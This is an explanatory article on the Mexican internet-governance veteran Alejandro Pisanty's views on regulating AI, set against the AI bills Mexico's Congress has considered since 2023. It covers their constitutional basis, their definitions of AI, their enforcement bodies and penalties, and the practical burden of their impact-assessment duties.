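# Alejandro Pisanty on Mexico's artificial intelligence bills

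## Who is Alejandro Pisanty, and which AI bills has Mexico's Congress considered?

Alejandro Pisanty is a Mexican chemist who has spent much of his public life on internet governance. He is a professor at the Faculty of Chemistry of the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM) and a former head of the university's computing services. He presided over the Internet Society's Mexican chapter from 1998 to 2017 and sat on the board of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the world's domain names. Since 2023, members of Mexico's Congress have repeatedly proposed regulating artificial intelligence. At the start of December 2026, Mexico still had no general law on the subject, and many sponsors of these proposals think Congress must amend the Constitution before it can pass one.

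### From chemistry to internet governance

Pisanty earned his degrees at UNAM, up to a doctorate in physical chemistry, and did postdoctoral work at a Max Planck institute in Stuttgart from 1984 to 1986. In the 1990s he moved from science into running computers and networks. *Pisanty, Alejandro*, an old Internet Governance Forum biography, lists him as head of the graduate school in chemistry (1993–1995), technical secretary of UNAM's computing council (1991–1997) and coordinator of distance education (1995–1997). He later became director general of academic computing.

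These jobs had influence beyond the university because UNAM was one of the places where the Mexican internet began. The Internet Hall of Fame's *Alejandro Pisanty* credits him with expanding the university's network and creating its first public key infrastructure, the system of cryptographic keys that makes digital signatures possible. In 1997 he promoted the founding of CUDI, a consortium that runs a high-speed research network for Mexican universities, and became its first chair. He led the Mexican chapter of the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, for nineteen years and also served on the society's international board. According to a short ICANN biography, he received a career award in 2016 from LACNIC, the registry that hands out internet addresses in Latin America and the Caribbean, and entered the Hall of Fame in December 2021.

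ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, coordinates the top level of the domain name system so that a web address leads to the same place from any country. It also coordinates the distribution of the numerical addresses behind those names, but it has no authority over what people publish. Pisanty's term on its board ended in June 2007. According to the Internet Society's *Alejandro Pisanty*, he was vice-chair for several years and led the committee that reorganised ICANN in the early 2000s.

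ICANN makes its rules through multistakeholder consultation, in which governments, companies, technical experts, academics and civil society take part. For generic domains such as .com, for example, staff write a report on a problem and publish it for comment. A council of registries, registrars, businesses, internet providers and non-commercial users then votes on whether to open a policy process. If it does, a working group, often open to anyone, drafts recommendations, publishes them for public comment and revises them. If a supermajority of the council approves the final version, ICANN's board must adopt it unless more than two-thirds of the board find it contrary to the interests of ICANN or its community. Governments advise the board through a separate committee and have no vote on the council.

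Pisanty worked in several parts of this arrangement. He helped to found the group for non-commercial holders of domain names, and as a board member he co-chaired a joint working group with the governments' committee. He also defended the model outside ICANN, as a member of the United Nations' Working Group on Internet Governance in the mid-2000s, when some governments and intergovernmental organisations wanted more control for states. The Internet Society writes that he argued "successfully" for keeping governance consensus-based and open to all the parties. The Internet Society was itself a party to that dispute, so it may overstate his success, but his position is clear.

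### Earlier campaigns in Mexico

Pisanty dealt with Mexican lawmakers long before they took up AI. In 2009 Congress considered a tax on telecommunications services that would have covered internet access, and users protested under the hashtag #InternetNecesario ("the internet is necessary"). The Internet Hall of Fame says Pisanty co-led the campaign, which it credits with stopping the tax. It also credits him with helping to defeat a tax on digital devices and change policy on the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, a copyright and trademark enforcement treaty that alarmed internet users in many countries.

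Less detail is available about his work on telecommunications law. A 2014 biography from Cyber Dialogue, a Canadian conference on internet policy, lists it among the subjects of his campaigns, along with internet taxes and online intellectual property. In one case, UNAM and the Internet Society's Mexican chapter were among those who worked to keep the 5.7 to 5.8 GHz radio band open for wireless communication.

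These accounts come from organisations that were honouring him or presenting him as a speaker, and the Internet Society runs the Hall of Fame. They establish which causes he took up, but it is harder to say how much of each result was due to him, since he shared the leadership with others.

### How a bill becomes law, and why Article 73 comes first

The president, any deputy or senator, a state legislature or a large enough group of citizens may submit a bill (*iniciativa*) to the Mexican Congress. The chamber that receives it sends it to one or more committees. The committees write a *dictamen*, a report that recommends approving, changing or rejecting the bill, and the full chamber votes on the report. The other chamber then repeats the process. If both agree, the president either publishes the law in the official gazette, the *Diario Oficial de la Federación*, or returns it with objections,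 which two-thirds of each chamber can override. Outsiders may speak during this process, for instance at a *conversatorio*, a discussion to which a committee invites them.

By May 2025, the government's legislative database listed 105 bills since 2018 that mentioned artificial intelligence. Committees had rejected 56 of them, and a sponsor had withdrawn one more. Congress had approved none of the pending bills that actually dealt with AI.

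A constitutional amendment is harder to pass because it needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present in each chamber and then the approval of a majority of the state legislatures. Sponsors propose one anyway because the Constitution leaves to the states any power it does not expressly give to the federation, and Article 73 lists the subjects on which Congress may legislate. Section XVII of that article covers information and communication technologies, broadcasting, telecommunications and the internet, but does not mention AI.

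Congress's power to legislate on AI is least certain for a general law, which divides a subject among the federation, the states and the municipalities, because such a law imposes obligations on the states. The Senate AI commission, which is preparing a legal framework under Rolando Zapata Bello, takes the cautious view, though one could argue that Congress needs no new power because AI is already an information technology. The commission plans to amend Article 73, and also Article 3, which deals with education, before passing a general law, according to El Economista's *México regula la inteligencia artificial por sectores mientras aplaza la ley general* (2026). It has counted 17 existing laws and regulations that Congress would then have to bring into line.

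The states have also been legislating on AI. El Imparcial's *La inteligencia artificial avanza más rápido que las leyes en México* (2026) reports about 200 AI bills in state congresses and 39 approvals, though only two states had defined AI. The best practical argument for an amendment is probably that a company operating nationally could face different duties in different states, often without knowing which of its systems the rules cover.

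### The bills since 2023

In May 2023, Ignacio Loyola Vera, a deputy of the conservative National Action Party (PAN), introduced the first bill in the current series, a proposed law on the ethical regulation of AI and robotics. In October, Jaime Bueno Zertuche, a deputy of the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI), proposed a national AI agency. Senator Gustavo Madero, who had won his seat for the PAN, introduced another bill in November. None of the three bills became law. Morena, the governing party, had its own proposal by March 2024.

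In May 2024 Jesús Alberto Velázquez Flores, a deputy of the left-wing Party of the Democratic Revolution (PRD), proposed adding AI to Article 73 of the Constitution. His bill went to the committee on constitutional points, according to *Piden facultar al Congreso de la Unión para expedir leyes* (2024), a bulletin from the Cámara de Diputados, the lower chamber. The bill would have let Congress set the bases on which the federation, the states and the municipalities act, which amounts to a power to pass a general law.

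The PAN, Morena, the PRI and the Labour Party (PT) introduced nine more proposals to amend Article 73 between 6 February and 30 April 2025. Seven were nearly identical and did little more than add artificial intelligence to section XVII. A PAN proposal would also have banned discrimination arising from the use of AI and created a national agency for AI and cybersecurity. Herrera Ruiz, a Morena deputy, proposed a separate section allowing general laws on AI and other emerging technologies. All nine were still in committee that May, even though the four parties wanted much the same change, so disagreement over substance can hardly be the only reason they stalled.

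Legislators also continued to submit bills to regulate AI directly. Gabriela Jiménez Godoy, the deputy leader of Morena's group in the Chamber of Deputies, submitted one in April 2025. Óscar Bautista Villegas, a Green Party deputy, submitted another in September, and Guerra Mena submitted one in December. In July 2025, the Senate AI commission published a working document that proposed a General Law to Regulate and Promote Artificial Intelligence. It was a draft for discussion and had not yet entered the legislative process.

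On 11 February 2026 Karina Isabel Ruiz Ruiz, a Morena senator, submitted a bill for a national law on the use of AI in the public and private sectors, with a new national agency to apply it. The commission's plan came out of the same chamber within months of her bill. El Economista noted that the two differ because the commission starts from a constitutional reform and shares powers among levels of government. Her bill was still in committee in July.

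The commission itself came close to submitting a bill that spring. On 21 April 2026 it announced that it was ready to submit one, and on 30 April that it was preparing a legal framework and a national plan. Congress's ordinary session closed that week without a comprehensive bill reaching the floor. Congress did pass narrower measures, and by July Mexico had federal rules on cloning performers' voices and images and on the algorithms that manage work on digital platforms.

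Jiménez Godoy returned to the constitutional question in August, when she presented her amendment to the Permanent Commission, the smaller body that sits while Congress is in recess. The amendment would change section XVII of Article 73 to let Congress pass laws on the use and implementation of AI systems, according to La Verdad's *Legislaría Congreso uso de la IA* (2026). Navarrete Lezama (2026) reports her reasons in *Proponen facultar a Congreso para legislar en materia de IA*. She argued that AI bills had accumulated since 2023 without result. Seven states, among them Jalisco, Querétaro and Sinaloa, had legislated on AI or synthetic content since 2024, and she warned that without a federal power to legislate, Mexico would end up with 32 parallel regimes. She also said that no constitution in the world mentions AI, so Mexico's could be the first.

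Her other argument rests on a Supreme Court ruling, Direct Amparo 6/2025, which Reyes reports she cited in *Morena Unveils Constitutional Reform to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*. The court observed that Mexican law does not address several issues, including the use of protected works as training data and the ownership of inventions made with AI. That is evidence of a gap in the law, but a gap does not by itself prove that Congress lacks the power to fill it. Jiménez Godoy promised that Congress would work with the state legislatures and ask for their proposals once the amendment passed. However, the phrase she wants to add does not divide any powers. She would leave that to a later law, whereas Velázquez Flores had written the division into the Constitution itself.

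Claudia Rivera Vivanco, another Morena deputy, also has a pending bill that stresses privacy, transparency and human rights. Cuarto Poder's *Morena se prepara para legislar sobre la Inteligencia Artificial* reports that she asked her party's group to start committee work on the bill after President Claudia Sheinbaum called for a debate on AI.

### Where the legislation stands in December 2026

In September a law before the end of the year still looked possible. Ricardo Monreal, Morena's leader among the deputies, had signalled that AI would be a priority for the session beginning on 1 September. Two weeks into the session, the constitutional amendment was still pending. La República's *Cámara de Diputados de México reconoció regulación de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026) reported that one group of deputies would support AI legislation once the amendment had passed. On 22 September Zapata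 Bello defended the commission's approach at UNAM's legal research institute. He wanted a flexible general law based on principles, which would also require the state to issue a national AI strategy. Deputy Hugo Luna Vázquez also wanted a general law, but a short one, a "flight plan" that left the harder questions to reforms in health, education, finance and intellectual property. Navarrete Lezama's *Avanza ley de IA entre alertas por falta de una estrategia nacional* (2026) described Congress as moving towards a law in late 2026.

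The Senate kept discussing the matter through the autumn. On 18 November López-Portillo (2026), in *¿Qué ley de IA necesita México?*, warned that a hurried law could do as much harm as having no rules. Six days later Quadratín's *Presentó AMDC 58 propuestas al Senado para fortalecer ley sobre IA* (2026) reported that the AMDC, an academy, had given the Senate 58 proposals and joined a round table on the bill, which suggests that a final vote was still some way off.

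At her press conference on 3 December, President Sheinbaum called regulation "indispensable" and set a later date, announcing that forums with specialists and legislators would begin in 2027 (Gutierrez, 2026, *Sheinbaum considera indispensable regular la inteligencia artificial en México*). Their subjects will include education, business, public services and data centres. Castillo Vázquez (2026), in *México no puede quedarse atrás en la regulación de la IA*, quotes her as saying that Mexico cannot fall behind other countries but needs a discussion first to avoid a mistake in regulating. She added that she had recently asked the visiting head of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, for the company's views on regulation, and that it had shared them.

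Zócalo's *Aplaza Sheinbaum a 2027 foros para regular la inteligencia artificial en México* (2026) treated the announcement as a postponement, since Sheinbaum had been calling for regulation during 2026. That reading seems fair. Her announcement does not bind the Senate, which could in principle still act on its own. But the ordinary session ends on 15 December, and the commission's plan requires a constitutional amendment, approved by most state legislatures, before any general law.

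## What has Pisanty said about regulating AI and about these bills?

Pisanty may have commented on a specific Mexican AI bill, but no such statement has come to light. His recorded views on regulating AI are general and come from a panel at UNAM in August 2023, two sessions of the United Nations' annual Internet Governance Forum (IGF) in December 2024 and June 2025, and emails to an IGF mailing list in March 2026. In one of those emails he criticised AI legislation in Latin America as a whole, without mentioning Mexico. He also discussed AI with Lee Rainie, director of the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in the United States, in a 24-minute video, *Internet Hall of Fame member Alejandro Pistanty on AI*, which the centre published without a transcript.

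His main position hardly changed over those years. He wants governments to regulate particular uses of AI, using existing rules as far as possible, and thinks trying to regulate AI as a whole would do damage.

### Regulating one application at a time

The UNAM panel met on 29 August 2023, three months after Loyola Vera introduced the first of the current bills. The Mexican Academy of Sciences and UNAM's Centre for Complexity Sciences organised it to follow a lecture on ChatGPT. *La AMC y el C3 inauguran CITA con un panel interdisciplinario* (Rueda, 2023) reports that Pisanty said internet governance held several lessons for AI, including to reach agreements on specific subjects where there are problems to solve. He asked people to calm the "itch to regulate everything" and to look at AI application by application to understand what is really needed.

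As Rueda explains it, the proposal is to start with what AI does in a particular field, such as medical devices, publishing or political propaganda, and extend the arrangements that already govern that field. A program that reads X-rays, for instance, would count as a medical device, and the health regulator would apply its existing tests and add whatever they lacked. Pisanty wanted to avoid regulation that is very robust but impractical. This is the closest he comes to objecting on grounds of feasibility, but the wording is Rueda's, and she gives no example of a rule that nobody could obey or enforce.

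He gave details of the proposal at the IGF. In the 2024 session, transcribed in Digital Watch's *DC-CIV & DC-NN* (2024), he recommended regulating sector by sector, as he said the United Kingdom had been doing. He would also rely on liability for commercial products and for public officials who buy systems that work badly. He said buying a system that hands out social security money unfairly was as bad as buying cars that kill people because they have no airbags. Digital Watch's *WS #187 Bridging Internet AI Governance From Theory to Practice* (2025) records that in 2025 he added government purchasing rules, which already bar discriminatory or harmful systems. He reasoned that AI amplifies harms and makes them less certain, but that people already know how to deal with probability and mostly need to adjust the scale.

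For this to work, existing law must cover most of the harms, and the authorities in each field must have the staff and knowledge to extend it. There is some reason to doubt the first condition. Yik Chan Chin, a Beijing professor who had studied liability for the IGF's policy network on AI, told the 2024 session that countries were still debating who should answer for an AI system and whether the responsibility should be civil or criminal. William Drake, a veteran of the internet governance debates, complained in 2025, shortly before Pisanty spoke, that people were grafting old rules onto AI, which he compared to applying the telegraph's rules to the telephone.

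Some harms also occur in many fields. Pedro Salazar, a jurist on the UNAM panel, described American software that estimated whether offenders would commit new crimes and led to bias and stigma. A similar fault could appear in hiring or lending, and under a purely sectoral system each regulator might have to discover it separately.

Vint Cerf, who co-designed the internet's basic protocols and works for Google, replied to Pisanty in the 2025 session. He also favoured looking at applications, but he put more weight on the risk to users. He thought the provider of a high-risk service, such as medical diagnosis or financial advice, should have to show that it had taken widely agreed steps to reduce the risk. This is arguably a larger addition than Cerf presented it as, because somebody has to decide which uses are high-risk, and that is a large part of what a general AI law would do.

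### What counts as AI

Pisanty's clearest objection concerns definitions. He told the 2024 session that people talking about AI mostly mean generative systems, which produce text, images, video or audio from a written request, but that the term also covers molecular modelling and weather forecasting. He sorted the uses of AI into three: finding patterns in information that looks chaotic, finding exceptions in information that looks regular, and extrapolating from either. He said extrapolation is always risky when a model has been calibrated only for interpolation, that is, for cases between those in its data, and he gave this as the reason chatbots make things up.

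Pisanty, a chemist, therefore warned legislators that a country that dislikes misinformation produced with chatbots might write a rule against "artificial intelligence" that also keeps its scientists out of what he called the molecular modelling revolution in pharmaceuticals. Cerf agreed that the field is broad. Digital Watch quotes Cerf as saying that Google had found machine learning better at predicting the weather than the standard equations of fluid flow. In 2025 Pisanty made the same argument using protein folding and credit card fraud detection, which have little in common beyond being called artificial intelligence.

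A law can define AI broadly but impose duties only on certain uses, in which case a laboratory modelling proteins would have nothing new to comply with. Pisanty's argument assumes that the duties apply to everything the law defines as AI, so it is strong against a bill written that way but much weaker against one with narrower duties. He also gave no example of a law that had held back research in the way he feared, though few AI laws were old enough in 2024 to provide one.

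Pisanty wants legislators to decide the purpose of a rule as well as its scope. In 2025 he asked whether they wanted more competition, less discrimination, more respect for intellectual property or better access for poorer countries, because each aim would require a different institution. A competition authority, for example, would be an unusual choice to handle complaints about bias.

### Conduct and technology

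At the 2024 session Pisanty also argued that regulators should separate what people intend from what technology adds. He said criminals who once used the post or the fax now use the internet, which lets them work on a larger scale, hide their identity and cross borders. He applied the same reasoning to misinformation, which he traced back at least to the Babylonians. AI makes it easier to spread, he said, but a person still creates it for a purpose. He would therefore regulate the behaviour, or teach users not to fall for it, rather than regulate the technology.

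This is persuasive where somebody means to do harm, as with fraud or propaganda. It is less persuasive for discrimination, which can be unintentional. If an agency trains a benefits system on old records, for example, the system might treat some groups worse. Pisanty's remarks on public purchasing provide a partial answer, since he would hold the official who bought the system responsible. But that helps only if the official could have found the fault before buying it.

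Wanda Muñoz, a human rights specialist whom Pisanty had recommended as a speaker, disagreed with him by name. He had cited a French paper calling for an end to "demonising" AI. Muñoz found the word unhelpful because people often used it against those who pointed to documented harms. She had worked on a study for the Global Partnership on AI that consulted more than 200 people on five continents. She said that possibly their most common demand was for regulation to ensure accountability and reparation when AI violates human rights. She also said that avoiding discrimination takes positive action, because discrimination already exists in data and institutions.

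They also disagreed about international bodies. Pisanty saw no need for a UN agency on AI or for the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy that UN members had adopted that September, and preferred a "federated approach". Muñoz thought the UN had problems but was necessary for countries to negotiate with some equality. Her argument about discrimination seems stronger than his, since a rule about intentions would not cover much of what she described. But Pisanty had not said that AI was harmless, and he had warned against overconfidence in the same sentence in which he mentioned demonising.

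### Rules without research money

Pisanty's harshest words in 2024 were for legislators who regulate AI without investing heavily in research and development. "They are lying to you, they are cheating you," he said. He argued that such legislators block innovation at home, and their country ends up getting the technology from abroad anyway, in ways it cannot control. He wanted governments to build large computing facilities that everyone could use to develop AI, and he named Denmark, Japan and Italy as countries that had recently done something similar.

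He connected this with the writer Akash Kapur's proposal to replace "digital sovereignty" with "digital agency". Pisanty took it to mean that a country gains more by becoming capable, even if it has to share control with foreign partners, than by closing its borders and writing many rules. He said such rules were mostly copied from the countries that had developed the technology, and that they were based on fear.

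The claim about investment is easier to accept than the one about regulation, because a country without computers or researchers will import its AI whatever its laws are. The claim about regulation holds only if the rules themselves would stop work that local firms and universities could otherwise do. One could also argue that a country that imports most of its AI has good reason to protect its citizens from systems it had no say in designing, even if it cannot afford to build its own. Legislators who regulate for this reason may be neglecting research, but they are not necessarily lying to anyone.

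### Why companies would come to the table

Pisanty has long defended multistakeholder consultation, but he does not assume that it will work for AI. In 2024 he suggested that governments might have to "scare the companies" with the prospect of harder regulation before they would sit down with academics, users and rights holders. His precedent was ICANN, where, by his 2025 account, domain name companies agreed to work with civil society and the technical community because they feared that the US government would impose strong competition rules.

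He then asked why OpenAI, Google or Meta would agree to limit themselves alongside their customers and possible competitors, in an arrangement they would also have to help pay for. He insisted that technical experts must always be present, because the other participants need to know what the technology can and cannot do. Digital Watch reports that he called the technical community a "pillar" rather than one more participant, a description he took from a recent ICANN paper.

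Others in the room were gloomier. Drake had already said he did not expect the American and Chinese companies to support voluntary international standards. Andrew Campling, who works on internet standards, spoke after Pisanty and thought a few dominant firms could easily drag out a multistakeholder process until its results were irrelevant. He would draw on the experience of social media and start with a legal duty of care and wide use of the precautionary principle, which lets regulators act before they have full proof of harm.

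Pisanty returned to the problem on 3 March 2026, in a thread on the mailing list of the IGF's coalition on core internet values. Olivier Crépin-Leblond, who had co-chaired both IGF sessions, had started the thread, *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?* (Crépin-Leblond, 2026), by sending an article by the analyst Charles Mok. Mok doubted that most people in AI governance knew anything about internet governance, or had even heard of ICANN. Pisanty replied that AI has, so far, no central point of control or coordination like the domain name system. That weakens his own precedent. A company that sells domain names depends on a single shared system, so it has to care who runs it, whereas an AI company can train and sell a model without any central body.

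He therefore looked to the history of tobacco and environmental regulation. Powerful companies, he wrote, first deny the problem, then its importance, and then their own responsibility, which they shift to the people harmed. When they start to fear rules imposed from outside, they accept the mildest regulation available, then weaken and capture the regulator. Companies need strong incentives at the point when they accept regulation, he argued, including some reason to pay for the institutions. He thought that NetMundial, a multistakeholder conference on internet governance in Brazil, and its follow-up ten years later had overlooked funding entirely.

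Christian de Larrinaga, another member of the list, called this a "wise intervention". He compared using internet governance for AI to managing a wildflower meadow with a box of spanners, and added that no single agency could share out the energy, water and industrial capacity that AI depends on. Pisanty was a little more hopeful. He thought it conceivable that multistakeholder governance would suit some AI problems if they were well defined.

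The plan depends on a threat that companies believe. This is in tension with his advice to legislators to calm their itch to regulate, but the two are compatible if the threat is aimed only at a particular harm. The threat would probably also have to come from a large market. The US government could frighten the domain name industry in the 1990s, but it is less clear that Mexico could do the same to OpenAI. He does not complain in any of these remarks about whom Mexican legislators have consulted.

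### The remark about Latin America

Pisanty comes closest to discussing the Mexican bills in an email of 7 March 2026 in the same thread. Hadia Elminiawi, who had spoken at the 2025 session, had written that the internet follows the multistakeholder model while AI is "heavily regulated and policy driven". Pisanty agreed about Europe, but thought the United States was moving towards deregulated innovation combined with control of AI for national security, and that China was not far from that by very different means. He thought Japan and Singapore were looking for a balance more favourable to investment than Europe's.

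He added that Latin America and much of Africa were far behind in producing widely used services, while generating "tons of half-baked regulatory and legislative initiatives". The complaint resembles one he made in 2024 about countries that write rules and do not invest, but he did not explain in Crépin-Leblond's thread whether he meant a lack of funding, poor definitions or something else.

Nothing in the email suggests that the remark was about Senator Ruiz Ruiz's bill for a national AI law, which she had submitted less than a month earlier. Mexico has produced many AI bills, so "tons" would fit, but "half-baked" is a judgement about what a bill contains, and he did not discuss the contents of any.

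## How do the bills define AI, who would enforce them, and who was consulted?

An AI law applies only to systems that fit its definition of AI. Loyola Vera, Madero, Jiménez Godoy and Ruiz Ruiz wrote six definitions between them, because Jiménez Godoy and Ruiz Ruiz each put two in the same bill. The four also chose very different enforcers, from the national copyright institute to a new agency inside the science ministry.

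### Six definitions

Loyola Vera took the oldest definition from the Royal Spanish Academy's dictionary. Article 2-I of his *Ley para la Regulación Ética de la Inteligencia Artificial y la Robótica* defines AI as the scientific discipline of creating programs whose operations are comparable to those of the human mind, such as learning or logical reasoning. This wording is awkward in a statute because companies use programs rather than disciplines. A court would probably apply it to the programs, but "logical reasoning" could describe almost any software that follows if-then rules. The breadth matters because Article 15 would require every public or private entity to inform a new ethics council about its use of AI or robotics.

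Madero Muñoz's *Ley que Regula el Uso de la Inteligencia Artificial* defines AI by its outputs rather than by comparison with the mind. Article 2(d) covers computer systems that produce content, predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence the environments they interact with. The list closely resembles the one in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law, but the Commission also required the software to use a listed technique. Without that condition, a spreadsheet that forecasts a shop's sales would count as AI if the owner uses the forecast to order stock.

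Jiménez Godoy and her co-sponsors distinguished AI from an AI system in their bill (Gaceta Parlamentaria, *Anexo II-1-2*, 2025). Article 5-XVI defines AI as a system designed to emulate human capacities such as learning, perception or decision-making. Article 5-XXII defines an AI system as a set of algorithms, data models and other components that takes in data, analyses them by automated techniques and produces decisions, recommendations, predictions or actions, whether or not it emulates a person. The duties to assess, register and keep logs apply to AI systems, so this wider definition would probably decide most cases.

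Article 2 of Ruiz Ruiz's (2026) *Ley Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* defines AI as the branch of computing that develops systems which imitate intelligent behaviour. Article 12 defines it as any system, model or set of algorithms able to perform tasks that require human intelligence, including the automated generation, manipulation or analysis of images, audio, video or text. Ruiz Ruiz did not explain which definition should prevail. The phrase "require human intelligence" is also unstable, since a task arguably no longer requires a person once a machine can do it.

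### A spam filter, a credit score and a chatbot

Three ordinary programs illustrate these differences. An email company's spam filter learns from messages that users have marked as junk. A lender's credit-scoring program adds fixed points for income and years in a job, subtracts points for missed payments, and rejects anyone below a threshold. It does not learn from data. A shop's chatbot answers customers' questions in writing.

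| Program | Jiménez Godoy's bill, Article 5-XXII | Ruiz Ruiz's bill, Article 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Covered, but classed as minimal risk | Covered, as automated analysis of text |
| Fixed-rule credit score | Covered, and used in a "sensitive sector" | Arguable |
| Shop's chatbot | Covered, probably as limited risk | Covered, as generation of text |

Credit scores are hard to classify under Ruiz Ruiz's bill. A rejected applicant could argue that scoring counts as AI because judging borrowers used to take a loan officer's intelligence, and the lender could reply that adding up points is just arithmetic. The answer matters to the applicant, who is just as badly off whether the refusal came from a simple formula or a complicated model.

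Jiménez Godoy's bill is unclear about whether minimal-risk AI is exempt from regulation. Article 5-XI gives spam filters as an example of minimal-risk AI, which anyone may use without specific regulatory conditions. But Article 50 requires whoever is responsible for an AI system to have an incident protocol and report incidents to the authorities within 72 hours, with no exception for minimal risk. Article 49 also requires an impact assessment for every system used in a sensitive sector, so a hospital might have to assess its spam filter. A court would probably apply the exemption, but the sponsors could remove the doubt with one sentence. Ruiz Ruiz's bill has no exempt class. Her agency would sort systems by risk, but Article 15 requires every AI provider to keep a record of discriminatory incidents.

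Pisanty raised another example, molecular modelling, in 2024 when speaking about AI rules in general. Under Jiménez Godoy's bill, a laboratory's model for designing medicines would be an AI system, probably of minimal risk. However, Article 5-XIV bans AI that facilitates the development of chemical weapons, and the ban is to apply "broadly and preventively". A model that predicts which compounds are poisonous so that chemists can avoid them could also help someone look for poisons. A pharmaceutical laboratory would therefore want a clearer test, such as one based on the developer's purpose or the safeguards on access.

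The sponsors anticipated this kind of objection. They describe the bill in their explanatory statement as enabling rather than punitive, and write that no provision may become an unjustified barrier to legitimate experimentation, scientific research or ethical business. The principle is sensible, but it would have more force in an article of the bill. Article 4 lists principles for interpreting the law, including human dignity, technological sovereignty and data protection, but research is not among them.

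### Bueno Zertuche's agency

In 2023, Bueno Zertuche instead wanted an agency that would develop AI in Mexico as well as supervise it. Efekto10's *Proponen conformar la Agencia Mexicana para el Desarrollo y Aplicación* (2023) reported on 6 October that the agency would coordinate the efforts of government, academics and scientists. According to Hoja de Ruta Digital's *Diputado priista Jaime Bueno busca la creación de una agencia* (2023), he argued that Mexico needed to advance in AI to improve its technology and economy.

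The fullest description of the proposed AI agency is Flores's *Creating a national lead agency for artificial intelligence*, a case study for the International Science Council, a federation of scientific organisations. Flores describes a bill for an agency with a 14-member board but does not name its sponsor. The bill is almost certainly Bueno Zertuche's, since the month, the chamber and nearly all of the agency's name match. The board could be confused with Loyola Vera's ethics council, which would also have had 14 members, but the council would have elected its own president, while the president of Mexico would have chaired the agency's board. Flores once calls the agency "newly founded", but she also notes that the bill had further stages to go through, and Congress never created the agency.

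As Flores describes it, the agency would have been a decentralised public body with technical and managerial autonomy. It would have written a national AI strategy, carried out national policy, promoted AI in education and industry, and overseen responsible use. Ministries and other organisations would have had seats on the board, which would have approved the agency's programmes and issued recommendations. Its funding would have come from the federal budget, fees for services and donations. The board would have had six months to convene permanent forums and working groups.

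Having the president as chair would have given the agency political weight, but also made it harder for the agency to criticise the government's own AI systems. Flores had a more basic worry, that Mexico's austerity policy was keeping the country a user of foreign technology.

### Enforcers and penalties

Loyola Vera's proposed council would have had almost no power to punish breaches. Under Article 7, it would have reported them to a science council "for the corresponding sanctions", but the bill set no fines. Federal agencies would have had 90 days to make the necessary adjustments. Loyola Vera defended the bill in October 2023, saying Mexico had the talent to write its own code and make products it could patent (Cámara de Diputados, 2023).

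Madero avoided the cost of a new body by giving enforcement to the National Copyright Institute. Anyone with an interest could file a complaint, and the developer or seller would have five working days to answer and produce evidence, or ten with an extension. After examining the evidence, the institute would have at most five working days to decide. This might work for a dispute about a copied picture, but it is harder to imagine copyright officials judging whether a facial recognition system works worse for women of colour, one of the harms Madero cites, on evidence a company assembled in a week or two.

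Madero proposed fines of 100 to 2,000 units of account, a measure the government updates every year. At the 2023 value of 103.74 pesos, that was about 10,400 to 207,500 pesos, or roughly $600 to $12,000. The maximum would be a significant sum for a small business but a negligible one for a multinational. Madero did not want to scare off developers. Vocero, a Mexican news site, quoted him as saying at a discussion with other legislators and the head of the data protection authority that it was important not to boycott innovation but to direct it towards the good of humanity.

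Ruiz Ruiz's bill would create a much stronger regulator. The agency could investigate complaints, classify systems by risk, write technical standards for public and private bodies, and give federal departments binding opinions on the AI they buy. It would belong to the Ministry of Science, Humanities, Technology and Innovation, which would also be responsible for promoting AI research. The bill gives the agency no board and no budget of its own. Within 180 days of the law taking effect, the agency would have to open and the president would have to publish a national AI strategy.

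Article 43 lets the agency impose penalties ranging from a reprimand to the closure of a platform. Fines would be "proportional to the harm, risk or benefit obtained", with no minimum or maximum. Article 42 is a larger problem. It penalises anyone who puts a system into use without the certification or registration the law requires, or who uses an unauthorised high-risk system, but no other article explains how to certify, register or authorise a private system, or defines high risk. The agency could presumably fill these gaps with its own standards, but until it did, a company could not know how to comply and would have good grounds to contest a penalty.

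Ruiz Ruiz argues in her explanatory statement that good regulation gives beneficial innovation a framework in which to prosper and does not slow innovation. That may be true in general, but it is hard to judge whether it is true of her bill because the agency would still have to write so many of the rules.

Zapata Bello, who chairs the Senate's AI commission, has defended a more modest law. Vocero reports that at the close of a national seminar on AI, he said the commission was preparing an "essential, elementary and basic" framework, with a national plan or strategy as a separate document from the executive branch. The government could then revise the strategy without returning to Congress. Even a basic law has to choose an authority and set penalties, the parts that the earlier sponsors found hardest.

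### What one duty would take

The impact assessment required by Article 49 of Jiménez Godoy's bill is a good test of feasibility because it is one of the most precise duties in any of the texts. The lender with the fixed-rule credit score would have to complete one, since Article 5-XXVII counts financial services as a sensitive sector.

Before using the score, the lender would have to assemble a multidisciplinary team to describe the score's purpose, the data behind it, the people it affects, the harm it might do to their rights or property, and the measures to reduce that harm. The team would also have to consider whether the risks differ by gender, age, disability or ethnicity. The lender would probably have difficulty checking for ethnic differences. To find out whether the score rejects more Indigenous applicants, it needs to know which applicants are Indigenous, and Mexican law treats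 ethnic origin as sensitive personal data. It could ask a sample of customers for consent or estimate ethnicity from where they live, but both methods can give misleading results.

The lender would then send the assessment to the competent authority for review and registration. Article 7 lists several ministries, the human rights commission, the consumer protection agency, state governments and a new audit unit called the National Algorithmic Audit Platform, so the lender might not know which one to approach. Article 49 sets no time limit for the review. Under Article 51 the lender would also have to enter the score in a national register, and could not use it to make significant decisions about people's rights without human intervention.

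The authority's task would be larger. Ruiz Ruiz cites a study by Amazon Web Services, which sells AI services, that found 495,000 companies in Mexico had begun using AI in a single year. If one in a hundred of them had a system that needed an assessment, and one examiner could review 50 assessments a year, the authority would need about 100 examiners for that year's new users alone. The examiners would need enough statistical training to notice when an assessment was wrong.

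The audit unit attached to Jiménez Godoy's proposed National AI Council would do this work, because the council could not. The council's members would be unpaid, would be required to meet only twice a year and would give non-binding opinions. Article 12 would let the council earn money from consulting and expert reports, which could create a conflict of interest if its clients included companies the unit had to audit.

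The duty could still have some effect without many inspectors. Under Article 54, a court deciding who is liable for harm would consider whether the system had the required assessment. Under Article 55, missing records or a refusal to cooperate with an audit would create a presumption of non-compliance. A lender that skipped the assessment would be in a weak position if a rejected applicant sued, and its lawyers would probably warn it of that risk. But this effect depends on applicants knowing that a program rejected them and being able to afford to sue.

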